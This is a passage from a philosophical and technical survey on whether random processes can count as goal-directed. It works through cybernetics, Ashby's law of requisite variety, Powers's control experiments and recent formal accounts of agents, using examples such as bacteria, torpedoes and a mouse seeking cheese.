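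The weakness of using expected utility is that the result depends on the exact numbers the utility function assigns. Suppose that a walker 10 units from zero makes a risky jump, which takes it to a distance of 5 with probability 0.9 and to a distance of 100 with probability 0.1. Its expected distance after the jump is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 100 = 14.5, so if utility is the negative of the distance, expected utility falls from −10 to −14.5. If utility is instead the negative of the square root of the distance, expected utility rises from −3.16 to −(0.9 × 2.24 + 0.1 × 10) = −3.01. Both functions have the same goal and assign higher utility to shorter distances. The results differ because the first function penalizes very large distances more heavily.

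An ordinary goal such as "reach the ship" does not specify a scale for measuring how close the system came. Adding one makes the concept more exact, as Carnap recommended, but the choice of scale also decides some cases. The test is safest when the result is the same on any scale, which happens if, for every distance one might care about, the system is more likely to end up within that distance of the goal.

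Expected value has the same problem with side effects as the comparison with chance. If utility is nearness to the sea, a leaf on a river does much better than a leaf that blows about at random. As with the ice, the probabilities favour the outcome, but nothing in the leaf responds to where it is.

### Holding the noise fixed

Sommerhoff and Nagel had tried to capture that kind of response directly, by asking what the system would do if circumstances were different. A threshold, a baseline or an average over outcomes does not capture it. One way to recover it is to treat the randomness as a hidden variable. Any process of the kind discussed here can be written as

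X′ = f(X, U),

where X is the present state, X′ is the next state, U is a random quantity that does not depend on X, and f is an ordinary function with no randomness in it. For the seeker, U could be a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, with the rule that the walker steps towards zero if U is below 0.52 and away from zero otherwise. Once the value of U is fixed, the process is deterministic. We could then apply Sommerhoff's definition to each value of U separately and report for what proportion of them the system passes.

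*Indeterministic Explanation I* makes a related move in the philosophy of explanation, reinterpreting explanations that look statistical within a theory of deterministic processes. The proposal about goal-directedness is also attractive because it would let us keep the old definitions unchanged. But it does not help with a criterion based on reaching the goal. For practically every sequence of values of U, the drifter reaches zero from any starting point, so such a criterion will still admit it. Sommerhoff's definition looks more promising because it requires the response to vary with the circumstances.

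But the probabilities do not determine the function f. Suppose a target lies to the left (X = 0) or right (X = 1) of a torpedo, and the rudder then turns left (X′ = 0) or right (X′ = 1). The torpedo hits the target if X′ = X. Let U be the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. In one model, X′ = X xor U, where "xor" (exclusive or) gives 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1, and 0 otherwise. In the other model, X′ = U.

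| Coin (U) | Target (X) | Rudder if X′ = X xor U | Rudder if X′ = U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | left | left | left |
| 0 | right | right | left |
| 1 | left | right | right |
| 1 | right | left | right |

In both models, the rudder is equally likely to turn left or right wherever the target is, so the transition probabilities are identical. But if we hold the coin fixed and move the target, the rudder always changes in the first model and never changes in the second. When the coin shows 0, the first torpedo hits targets on both sides and satisfies Sommerhoff's definition. When the coin shows 1, the torpedo's wiring is in effect reversed, and it misses on both sides. The second torpedo's rudder doesn't depend on the target, so it hits half the time by luck. By the proposed test, the first torpedo is goal-directed for half of the values of U, and the second for none.

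We could not tell which torpedo we had however many launches we watched, even if we placed the target ourselves, because each launch comes with a new coin toss. We would need to see the coin, or to repeat a launch with the same toss and the target in a different place. A programmer can repeat a simulation this way by reusing its random numbers, but a biologist cannot do the same with a bacterium. If the bacterium's tumbles are truly random, there may be no fact about how the same tumble would have gone in a weaker gradient.

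The fair coin is an extreme case, and for biased systems the probabilities do rule out some models. Under the rule given above, the seeker would step towards zero from both one unit to the left and one unit to the right for 52 per cent of the values of U. Under another rule with the same transition probabilities, it steps right from the left of zero if U is below 0.52, and right from the right of zero if U is below 0.48. Its direction then depends on its position only for the 4 per cent of values between 0.48 and 0.52, where it steps towards zero from both sides. No rule with these probabilities can reduce the share of values for which it does this below 4 per cent, so every model of the seeker includes some correct response to its position. For the drifter, this share can range from 0 to 50 per cent.

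A defender of the proposal could reply that f should describe the actual mechanism, not just any function that fits the probabilities. That would distinguish the two torpedoes, provided that there is a mechanism and someone can inspect it. Otherwise, a criterion for stochastic systems has to define a response as a change in the *probability* of an action when circumstances change. By this definition, the bacterium responds to its gradient, but neither torpedo responds to its target, because moving the target leaves the probability of a left turn at one half.

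## Which earlier theories already used probabilities or degrees?

Writers on cybernetics and management had been describing regulation and purpose with probabilities for more than ten years when Wallenmaier complained in 1973 that the accounts of Sommerhoff and Nagel were deterministic and all-or-none. Even Sommerhoff's scheme allows for chance and degree. In *The Next Thirty Years* (1967), the psychologist Fred Emery pointed out that directive correlation can vary in the range of starting conditions, in the range of circumstances that have a matching response, in its time scale, and in how well the responses match the circumstances. The quality of the match shows in the "probability or precision" with which the system achieves its goal. Probability is what is lacking in a heater that adjusts correctly to the weather on 95 days out of 100 and fails to adjust on the other five. If the heater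 adjusts every day but leaves the room up to two degrees from its setting, the shortfall is in precision, and its behaviour need not involve chance.

### Producers and purposeful states

The philosopher C. West Churchman and the operations researcher Russell Ackoff wrote an early article on cybernetics, "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics", which the bibliography *Publications of Russell L. Ackoff* (2006) lists under 1950. Ackoff later defined purpose by probabilities of choice, and in 1972 he and Emery published a book on the subject, *On Purposeful Systems*.

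The approach rests on a weaker relation than sufficient causation. *Towards a System of Systems Concepts* (Ackoff, 1971) defines one thing as a producer of another, its product, if the first is necessary but not sufficient for the second in a given environment and period. Anything else the product needs is a coproducer. For example, in winter, in a house with no other heating, a heater is a producer of a room temperature of 20 degrees, and the electricity supply is a coproducer.

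Ackoff called a producer a "probabilistic cause", but the relation doesn't require chance. If the heater, the electricity and a closed window together guarantee 20 degrees, each of them is a producer even in a deterministic world. The result is uncertain only to someone who knows about the heater but not the window. A producer must also be necessary for its result, which excludes some causes that a probabilistic account should include. A bacterium may drift into food without swimming, so swimming isn't necessary for reaching it, even if it makes success far more likely.

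Ackoff used the same idea to separate reactions from responses. An event is a reaction if some other event is sufficient for it, as when flicking a switch turns on a light. It is a response if the other event is necessary but not sufficient, as when a person turns on a light because it has got dark. On this view a thermostat only reacts. Ackoff therefore classed a heating system with a thermostat as "state-maintaining", together with the compass, which fits badly with the usual use of the thermostat as an example of goal-directedness. He reserved "goal-seeking" for systems that can behave differently in the same circumstances until they reach their goal. His example was an electronic rat that turns right when it hits a maze wall and tries the opposite direction if it is blocked again. The rat's rule involves no chance either, and its turns vary because each failure changes its internal state.

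Probabilities do more work in the definition of a purposeful state that appears in Ackoff (1962), in *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*. It uses three quantities:

- Pᵢ, the probability that the individual chooses course of action i;
- Eᵢⱼ, the probability that outcome j follows if the individual chooses i, which Ackoff called the efficiency of i for j;
- Vⱼ, the relative value of outcome j to the individual.

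An individual is in a purposeful state if at least two courses of action have a probability greater than zero, at least one outcome has a value greater than zero, and the two courses have different efficiencies, both greater than zero, for a valued outcome. In other words, the individual wants something and has two ways of pursuing it, one of which works better than the other.

In 1971, Ackoff defined the relative value of an outcome as the probability that a system would produce it if the system were certain to get whichever outcome in the set it chose. An observer could in principle estimate this probability from the system's choices alone, so saying what a system "wants" need not assume that it has a purpose.

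Suppose a commuter can go to work by train or by bus. The train gets her there on time with probability 0.9 and the bus with probability 0.6. If she could choose directly between arriving on time and arriving late, she would choose on time with probability 0.95, so the relative values of the two outcomes are 0.95 and 0.05. She takes the train with probability 0.8. Her chance of being on time is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.84, and the expected value of her state is 0.84 × 0.95 + 0.16 × 0.05 = 0.806. The table compares her with three commuters who have the same values but different habits.

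| | Probability of taking the train | Probability of being on time | Expected value | Purposeful state? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the train | 1 | 0.90 | 0.860 | No |
| Usually takes the train | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.806 | Yes |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.725 | Yes |
| Usually takes the bus | 0.2 | 0.66 | 0.644 | Yes |

The commuter who always makes the better choice fails Ackoff's first condition, because she takes the bus with probability zero. The condition therefore makes some randomness necessary for purpose, whereas Rosenblueth and his co-authors had used "random" to mean "purposeless". Ackoff may not have intended this, since he explained the condition as having two "potential" courses of action, and someone who never takes the bus could still take it. If that is what he meant, the condition should not be expressed as a probability of choice.

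The coin-tosser and the commuter who prefers the bus both meet the definition because it doesn't require an individual to favour the means that works better. The drifter on the number line also meets it. The drifter may step either way, and a step towards zero makes an early arrival more likely. Since it would also choose at random between guaranteed outcomes, every outcome has a positive relative value for it. The definition therefore allows for chance but doesn't distinguish purposeful choice from aimless choice, and it still gives only a yes-or-no answer.

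Ackoff used expected value to measure cooperation rather than goal-directedness. He defined one party's degree of cooperation with another as the expected value of the second party's state when the first is present, minus its expected value when the first is absent. A negative result means conflict. Similarly, subtracting the coin-tosser's expected value from each commuter's would give 0.081 for the one who usually takes the train and −0.081 for the one who usually takes the bus. Some later measures make comparisons of this kind.

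Ackoff's scheme also partly handles impossible goals. He defined an ideal as an outcome that a system can approach without limit but never reach, such as error-free observations. Someone trying to square the circle can therefore be in a purposeful state with respect to a closer approximation, since some ways of getting one are more efficient than others.

### Requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety (1956) sets a lower limit on the variation in outcomes that any regulator can achieve. Ashby presented it as a game played on a table of outcomes. A disturbance D determines the row, the regulator R sees the row and picks a column, and the entry where they meet is the outcome E. He assumed that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so a regulator that always picks the same column allows as many different outcomes as there are rows. With two columns to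 choose from, it can at best halve that number, and with three it can at best reduce it to a third.

The entropy form of the law covers disturbances and responses that vary at random. Let H(R|D) be the uncertainty that remains about the response once we know the disturbance, and define H(D|R) and H(E|R) in the same way. The assumption about columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). That is, once we know the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The proof starts from the equation

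H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R),

which holds because both sides equal the joint entropy of D and R. By the assumption, the right-hand side is no greater than H(R) + H(E|R). This is the joint entropy of R and E, which cannot exceed H(R) + H(E). Rearranging gives

H(E) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

The quantity in square brackets is the information the response carries about the disturbance. Each bit of this information can remove at most one bit of variation from the outcome.

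Suppose a room loses heat at one of eight equally likely rates, from 0 to 7 kilowatts, depending on the weather. This disturbance has an entropy of 3 bits. The heater has only four settings, 0, 2, 4 and 6 kilowatts, so its response has an entropy of at most 2 bits. The room's net heat gain must therefore have an entropy of at least 1 bit. A heater that always uses the highest setting that does not exceed the heat loss reaches this limit, because the net gain is then either 0 or −1 kilowatts, with equal probability.

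| Heat loss (kW) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater, wired correctly | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Net gain | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Heater, wired backwards | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Net gain | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −3 | −6 | −7 |

The heater wired backwards carries just as much information about the weather, but it leaves eight different outcomes, or the full 3 bits. The law limits what a regulator can achieve but does not guarantee that the regulator will reach that limit.

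Unreliability raises the limit. If a fault makes one of the 2 bits in the heater's setting random, the setting carries only 1 bit of information about the weather, and at least 2 bits of variation remain. The extreme case is the two torpedoes whose rudders depended on a coin. The target's side has an entropy of 1 bit, and the rudder carries no information about it, so the full bit remains in the outcome and each torpedo misses half the time. Sommerhoff required the response to vary with the circumstances, and the quantity in brackets extends this requirement to random processes and makes it a matter of degree. Ashby thought his scheme was equivalent to Sommerhoff's, with the disturbance in place of the coenetic variable.

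Low variation in the outcome is evidence of regulation only if the disturbance would otherwise have made the outcome vary. A cellar, for example, stays at a steady temperature without a heater. Ashby allowed for this by assuming that each outcome appears k times in a column, which lowers the limit by log₂ k bits. If thick walls made each neighbouring pair of heat losses equivalent, k would be 2, and the limit in the example would fall from 1 bit to 0. Ashby counted both a tortoise's shell and a fencer's skill at parrying as defences against disturbances. But the shell does not respond to the blow, so we have to ask how much the outcome would vary if the response stayed the same.

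Even when a regulator is clearly at work, we cannot infer its goal from its success in reducing variation. If the correctly wired heater supplied 3 kilowatts more at every setting, the net gain would always be 3 or 2. The room would be far hotter, but the entropy would still be 1 bit. Ashby noted that a good regulator must keep a variable within narrow limits and that these must also be the desired limits, but entropy measures only the narrowness. A thermostat that steadies the air temperature also steadies the softness of the butter on the table, and we cannot tell from the low variation which of the two it is for.

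Ashby's law thus covers both probability and degree, but it measures the degree of regulation rather than of goal-directedness. It also ignores how far apart the outcomes are, because entropy depends only on their probabilities. A room that spends half its time at 19 degrees and half at 21 has the same entropy as one that spends half at 5 and half at 35.

### The test for the controlled variable

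Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, measured variation by variance, which takes into account how far apart the values are. He used it to find out what a person was trying to do. He argued that control systems control what they sense, and vary their actions as much as necessary to do so. An experimenter can therefore disturb a variable and see whether the system's actions cancel the effect.

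In Powers's experiments, a person watched a cursor, a short bar of light on a screen, and moved a handle. The cursor's position was the sum of the handle's position and a disturbance, a smoothly varying random number that the person could not see. When Powers asked people to keep the cursor level with the middle of the screen, it typically strayed by about 2 per cent of the full scale, and the handle's movements were almost a mirror image of the disturbance.

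Another experiment used four cursors, each with an independent disturbance. A single handle moved all four, pushing the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. Powers asked the person to choose any one cursor and hold it steady. The experimenter then had to work out which cursor the person was controlling.

The expected variance V_exp of a cursor is the variance it would have if the handle and the disturbance were unrelated, which is the sum of their separate variances. The observed variance V_obs is how much the cursor actually varies. Powers combined them in a stability factor S that is zero if the person does not control the cursor, negative if their actions stabilise it and positive if their actions make it less stable. A formula that fits this description is

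S = 1 − √(V_exp / V_obs).

For example, suppose that the standard deviation is 10 millimetres for both the handle and the disturbance, and 2 millimetres for the cursor. The expected variance is 100 + 100 = 200, the observed variance is 4, and S = 1 − √50, or about −6.1.

Powers reported values of S from −4 to −9 for controlled cursors. By the formula above, their standard deviation was between a fifth and a tenth of what it would have been without control. For the other cursors, S varied between −1 and +1 on short runs, because the handle's movements sometimes happened to match a disturbance. On ten-minute runs, it was close to zero.

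He then covered the cursors with a strip of cardboard. Covering the controlled cursor ended the control, while covering the others made no difference. Powers considered a check like this essential, because a system can control only what it senses. The check also shows that the steadiness depends on a response to the cursor, which measuring variance alone could not establish.

The test identifies a goal more precisely than Ashby's law does. Powers switched off the disturbance at the start of a run to record where the person chose to keep the cursor, and this position stayed the same after the disturbance began. The goal could also be a movement instead of a fixed position. When he asked people to move the cursor in a slow rhythm, the cursor kept its rhythm under disturbance and the handle's movements became irregular.

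But the experimenter has to think of the right variable first. Powers also asked people to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of a single cursor. Some kept two cursors level while both wandered up and down, and a person could also keep three in a straight line. He counted 16 aspects that a person could control, including the positions of the four single cursors. An experimenter who tested only the single cursors might conclude that the person was not controlling anything. Other variables are hard to separate because they normally change together. A thermostat keeps both the room and its own sensor at about 20 degrees, so both would normally pass the test. If someone puts a lamp under the sensor, the sensor stays near 20 while the room gets cold.

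The experiments also complicate the idea that a system responds to something if changing it changes the probability of the system's actions. The handle's correlation with the disturbance, which people could not see, was usually above 0.99. Its correlation with the visible cursor they were controlling was usually below 0.1, because good control removes most of the variation in the variable that guides it. Someone who looked for a person's purpose by checking which visible things correlated with their actions could therefore overlook the cursor.

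Powers's measure comes in degrees and requires random disturbances. In his theory of the person, the handle's position was a mathematical function of the cursor's position, so the randomness in his equations came from the environment. The statistics do not depend on this assumption, because an unsteady hand would only bring S closer to zero.

A stochastic system can nevertheless make the score hard to interpret. Suppose many seekers and drifters start at zero, the seekers keep moving when they return there, and the drifters serve as the baseline for behaviour without control. After 10,000 steps, the drifters' positions have a standard deviation of 100 and the seekers' about 18, so S is about −4.7. After a million steps, the drifters' standard deviation is 1,000 and the seekers' is still about 18, so S is about −56. S changes because the drifters have spread out, although the seekers are no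 better at returning to zero. This problem did not arise in Powers's experiments because the disturbance stayed within the range of the screen.

Philosophers of teleology seem to have made little use of this work, and it is not clear why. Powers tried to explain a similar neglect in psychology. He thought psychologists had dismissed control theory as a mere analogy with machines and had been misled by a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics*. The arrow labelled "input" represented the system's target setting, which in an animal comes from inside, but psychologists took it for a stimulus from outside. Philosophers may simply have had trouble finding the work. Ackoff complained in 1971 that research on systems was scattered and that different writers used different terms for the same thing. He had published his own 1962 definition of a purposeful state in a Danish business journal.

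## Can a stochastic process be classified as goal-directed or not?

Ackoff's definition of a purposeful state allowed for chance and gave a yes-or-no answer, but a commuter who chose by tossing a coin satisfied it. A stricter definition could require a system's behaviour to be the best possible for some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) developed this idea for systems that behave randomly in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, and their companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), contains the proofs. The titles refer to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's argument that we can often predict a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The papers examine when this treatment is consistent, and leave open whether a "true" agent needs anything more.

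### Optimal behaviour

McGregor and colleagues describe a system only by its outward behaviour. Their description, which they call a transducer, has two parts:

- the probability of each output that the system might give next;
- for each such output, and each input that the system might receive, a new transducer that describes its behaviour from then on.

For example, one transducer describes the bacterium after a rise in concentration, and another, with a higher probability of tumbling, describes it after a fall. Each new change in concentration determines which transducer applies next. A transducer leaves out the mechanism, so the two torpedoes whose rudders depended on a coin toss in different ways have the same transducer.

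A teleo-environment is a transducer that models the system's surroundings. It takes the system's actions as input and outputs both a sensory signal and a signal of either "success" or "nothing". The system receives only the sensory signal. The system's supposed goal is to bring about success at least once, and further successes make no difference. For a policy π and a teleo-environment ε, let S(π, ε) be the probability of at least one success. The policy is optimal for ε if no other policy has a higher S for ε.

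When a policy is optimal for ε, McGregor and colleagues say we may describe the system as if it believed the world works like ε and wanted success, even if the real world works differently. For example, a torpedo that steers perfectly towards a decoy could be optimal for a teleo-environment in which the decoy is a ship.

This description also has to make sense over time. Bellman's principle, from the mathematics of planning, states that the rest of an optimal plan is optimal for the rest of the problem. McGregor and colleagues prove a version of it for teleo-environments. If the remainder of an optimal policy were not optimal, replacing it with a better one would improve the whole policy, so the original could not have been optimal. But in their version, the remaining problem is the one the system faces if it has *not yet succeeded*, even if it probably has.

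McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with two abstract environments whose probabilities fit the following story. A submarine fires two torpedoes at a ship, and the submarine's crew cannot see whether either hits. The first hits with probability 0.9. The ship stops if it is damaged and turns away if it is not, so the crew must decide where to aim the second torpedo, which is certain to hit if they aim at the right place.

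| Where the crew aim the second torpedo | Probability that the second torpedo hits | Probability of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| Where a damaged ship would be | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Where an undamaged ship would be | 0.1 | 1 |

If the goal is at least one hit, the crew should aim the second torpedo where an undamaged ship would be, even though the ship is probably not there, because a second hit on a damaged ship adds nothing. The crew therefore behave as if they believed that the first torpedo had missed. McGregor and colleagues call this kind of updating value-laden filtering, because it depends on the goal as well as the evidence.

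A more natural description of the same behaviour is that the crew believe the ship has stopped with probability 0.9, but only a *first* hit counts as success. Aiming at the stopped ship then has no chance of success and aiming at the moving one has a chance of 0.1, so the crew's choice is still optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that we can always redefine success in this way, and that the attributed beliefs then follow the ordinary rules of probability. The crew's behaviour does not determine which description is correct.

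### Noisy policies

Suppose the crew aim at the better place with probability 0.99 and at the other place with probability 0.01. Their chance of at least one hit is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999. This is less than 1, so their policy is not optimal, and being close to optimal does not count under the definition.

The same is true of any policy that mixes two others. If a system follows policy π₁ with probability α and policy π₂ otherwise, its probability of success is

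αS(π₁, ε) + (1 − α)S(π₂, ε).

The expected value of a randomising policy is an average over the actions it mixes, so the policy is optimal only if each of those actions is optimal. The crew's noisy policy would be optimal for the goal of firing two torpedoes, but not for hitting the ship.

The walkers on the number line show how much this matters. Suppose the goal is to reach zero from 100 units away within 2,500 steps. A perfect seeker is certain to succeed, while the seeker that steps towards zero with probability 0.52 succeeds with probability 0.59, so the second seeker is not optimal. A walker that steps the wrong way once in a million steps is not optimal either, although it is almost certain to arrive in time. Without a deadline, the seeker with p = 0.52 and the drifter both reach zero with probability 1, so both are optimal.

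Among goals with a deadline, the 0.52 seeker is optimal only for those that its steps cannot affect. It may step either way at every point, so its policy is a mixture of every possible way of choosing its steps. For the mixture to be optimal, all of these ways would have to be equally good.

McGregor and colleagues prove that a policy is *uniquely* optimal for some teleo-environment if and only if it is deterministic. To prove the "if" direction, they construct a teleo-environment for any given deterministic policy. At each step, success has a probability of three quarters as long as the system has followed the policy exactly, and becomes impossible once it deviates. Following the policy forever makes success certain, and every other policy has some chance of failure.

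This construction works just as well for a clock, which Rosenblueth et al. gave as an example of a machine without a purpose. We can describe the clock as if it believed that missing a tick would end all hope of success. A randomising policy can also be described this way, because every policy is optimal for a teleo-environment in which success never happens. If the criterion were optimality for *some* goal, every system would be goal-directed. Requiring unique optimality would still count the clock as goal-directed but would exclude the bacterium.

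McGregor and colleagues call their result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" for attempts to recognise agents by their behaviour. They regard treating a system as an agent as an optional perspective, so they do not offer optimality as a test that separates agents from other things. But they acknowledge that they cannot yet use their framework to determine which descriptions are more natural or useful. They suspect the answer may lie in the limits on what real systems can do.

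### Optimal within limits

A system with limited memory may do best by choosing at random. McGregor and colleagues adapt the problem of the absent-minded driver, who wants to leave a motorway at the second exit but cannot remember whether she has passed any exits. All the exits look the same, so she has to follow the same rule at each one. If she continues past each exit with probability c, she takes the second one with probability c(1 − c). This probability is highest at c = 1/2, when she succeeds a quarter of the time. A driver with a memory could continue once, then turn off, and always succeed.

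The absent-minded driver's random policy is uniquely optimal among policies without memory, but the beliefs we attribute to her no longer update consistently. Once she has passed one exit, she needs to take the next one, which she does with probability 1/2. Another driver without memory, who took every exit with probability 0.9, would do better from that point on. The argument for Bellman's principle fails here because combining "continue" at the first exit with "probably turn off" at the second would require memory.

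Limits on precision cause less trouble. McGregor and colleagues note that if the only restriction is a minimum probability for each action, we can combine policies freely, so Bellman's principle still holds. The submarine crew who choose the better aim 99 per cent of the time are optimal among policies that give every action a probability of at least 0.01. The 0.52 seeker is optimal for reaching zero by a deadline among walkers that must step each way at least 48 per cent of the time.

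This lets noisy agents count as goal-directed, but only if we have a reason to choose that set of policies. Among walkers that can step towards zero at most 48 per cent of the time, the avoider is also optimal for reaching zero. The formal definition allows any set of policies, even a single policy, which is then optimal for every goal. A biologist might justify a limit for the bacterium by measuring how accurately it can sense a gradient. Without such evidence, we could attribute any failure to a limitation and ascribe almost any goal to the system.

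### Beliefs inside a machine

Unlike McGregor and colleagues, who ignore what happens inside a system, Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from its internal states and ask whether we can consistently interpret them as beliefs. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the state of the world is hidden. The agent receives signals that depend on this state, and its actions affect how the state changes and how much reward the agent earns.

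The systems in question are stochastic Moore machines. At each step, such a machine gives an output that depends only on its internal state m, receives an input i, and moves to a new internal state m′, possibly at random. An interpretation assigns a belief to each internal state, in the form of a probability ψ(h|m) for every hidden state h. It also includes a model κ, where κ(h′, i|h, a) is the probability that action a in hidden state h leads to hidden state h′ and input i. If a is the machine's output in state m, the interpretation must meet two conditions:

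- whenever the machine can move from m to m′ on an input i that the model allows, the new belief must follow from the old one by Bayes' rule, so that ψ(h′|m′) = Σₕ κ(h′, i|h, a)ψ(h|m) ÷ Σₕ,ₖ κ(k, i|h, a)ψ(h|m), where k runs over all the possible next hidden states;
- the output in each internal state must be an optimal action for the belief assigned to that state.

Biehl and Virgo show that such machines exist by building one from a problem that E. J. Sondik had solved in 1978. Its internal state is a number between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1 rather than 2. The machine outputs action 1 if its state is below 0.1188 and action 2 otherwise. Suppose its state is 0.1. According to the model, action 1 makes the hidden variable 1 at the next step with probability 0.2 if it is 1 now, and with probability 0.5 if it is 2 now. The probability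 that it will be 1 is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.47. The machine then receives input 2, which has a probability of 0.8 if the variable is now 1 and 0.4 if it is 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of 1 becomes

(0.47 × 0.8) ÷ (0.47 × 0.8 + 0.53 × 0.4) ≈ 0.64,

and the machine's own rule does move it from 0.1 to 0.64.

A machine whose model does not match its real surroundings still qualifies if it updates its beliefs correctly and acts optimally on them.

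The definition covers machines whose internal states change at random, but this randomness can have hardly any effect. If a machine could move to either of two states after the same input, both states would have to represent the same belief, because Bayes' rule gives only one updated belief. Biehl and Virgo use a single optimal action for each belief, so the machine would also act the same way in both states. A machine that starts in a known state and receives only inputs that are possible under its model must therefore behave deterministically. A bacterium that sometimes runs and sometimes tumbles after identical signals does not meet the definition.

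Biehl and Virgo adopt these strict conditions for precision and do not claim that they are realistic for living things. They suggest that random outputs may suit other cases, and they exclude approximate updating to keep the definition simple. Even if random outputs were allowed, a noisy bacterium would not qualify if each action still had to be optimal.

### Adapting to different effects

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is ideal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

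The main example for the test for agency is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3.

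1. List the variables, and give each one a mechanism, which is the rule that connects it to its causes. The variables are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Their mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the probability that the cheese is on the right.
2. Change one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and see whether the decision rule changes. Each change has to last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about it. If the cheese is now on the right with probability only 0.1, the mouse should start choosing left. It should also do so if the ice now makes it slip three times in four.
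3. Check whether the mouse wants each thing for its own sake. If it gets the cheese or not regardless of its position, it no longer has a reason to adapt to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the mouse's response to the cheese passes the check.
4. Check whether the mouse adapts because of what its choice brings about. If its position no longer depends on its choice, it should stop adapting to the location of the cheese.
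5. If a response passes both checks, classify the variable that responds as a decision and the variable it responds to as a utility. The mouse's choice is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is its utility.

The test compares probabilities, so it doesn't require the mouse to choose perfectly. A mouse that chooses the better side only 60 per cent of the time would pass if it switched sides when the cheese did and stopped doing so when its choice no longer mattered. In principle, any change in the probabilities counts, however small, but an experimenter with a limited number of trials would need a threshold for deciding that a change was not just luck.

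However, Kenton and colleagues guarantee a correct result only under several assumptions, including that every agent always maximises its expected utility. This assumption matters in step 4 if, for example, a mouse keeps turning towards the cheese out of habit after its choice has stopped affecting its position. The test would then not count this choice as a decision, although the habit may have developed because turning that way used to lead to cheese. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that without their stronger assumptions, the test may find decisions where there are none.

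The test also treats the thermostat differently from most accounts of goal-directedness. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat has not adapted, the test does not count it as an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say much the same about computer programs that learn by trial and error, where the training process adapts but a program that no longer learns does not.

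The bacterium probably belongs with the thermostat. If running up a gradient began to take it away from food, an individual might keep doing so, though natural selection could change the behaviour over many generations. Appealing to selection conflicts with the system-property view, which disregards a system's history. Sommerhoff and Nagel asked whether a system compensates for a change in its circumstances, whereas Kenton and colleagues ask whether it would change its *way* of compensating if that stopped working. This much stronger requirement seems better suited to testing for learning or planning than for goal-directedness in general.

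*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a graded measure (MEG) based on how well a goal predicts behaviour. It objects that Kenton and colleagues' test for agents never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. A modeller can describe the same situation with or without separate mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent only when they are included, although the two descriptions are essentially the same causal model. A defender of the test could require modellers always to include these variables, but would still need a rule for identifying mechanisms.

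### Actions and random events

To apply any of these criteria, we must already know which events are the system's actions. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, do not assume this knowledge. They consider Markov chains with many parts, in which the state of all the parts at one moment fixes the probabilities of their states at the next. A deterministic example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours. Some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. A glider occupies different cells as it moves, so Biehl and Polani treat entities as spatiotemporal patterns, which specify the states of particular parts at particular times. The theorist must choose which patterns count as entities.

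Philosophers often distinguish an action, which an individual makes happen, from an event that merely happens to it. But in a Markov chain, the transition probabilities already cover everything that can happen, so no entity can make anything happen beyond them. Biehl and Polani instead define actions as events that nothing in the entity's surroundings could predict. An entity performs an action between times t and t + 1 if, in some other possible history, there is an entity that

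- occupies the same parts at time t;
- has exactly the same surroundings at time t;
- differs from the first entity at time t + 1.

Suppose a bacterium is surrounded by exactly the same water in two possible histories. In one it runs next, and in the other it tumbles. If the bacterium counts as an entity in both histories, the run and the tumble are both actions.

This definition applies regardless of why the two bacteria behave differently. One may be in a different internal state because it sensed a rising concentration a moment earlier. Or the two may be identical at time t and differ afterwards purely by chance. Biehl and Polani acknowledge that their reasoning suggests that all truly random events are actions, which they call "against our intuition". They rely on the choice of entities, or on a future definition of goal-directedness, to exclude such events.

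Choosing the entities carefully would exclude some of them. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017), a longer treatment of the same framework, proposes counting only "completely locally integrated" patterns as entities. Roughly, these are patterns whose parts make one another more probable. A coin toss independent of everything else could not be part of such a pattern, so it could not be an action.

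Using goal-directedness to exclude random events is harder. If we have to know a system's actions before we can ask whether they serve a goal, we cannot also use the goal to decide which events are actions. Random events can also be useful, and Biehl and Polani themselves mention random number generators as a possible example. If we excluded every random event, we would exclude the random turns that help *E. coli* reach food. It would be better to ask whether the bacterium's whole policy serves a goal, since no single turn is aimed at the food.

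## Can goal-directedness be measured from movements and outcomes?

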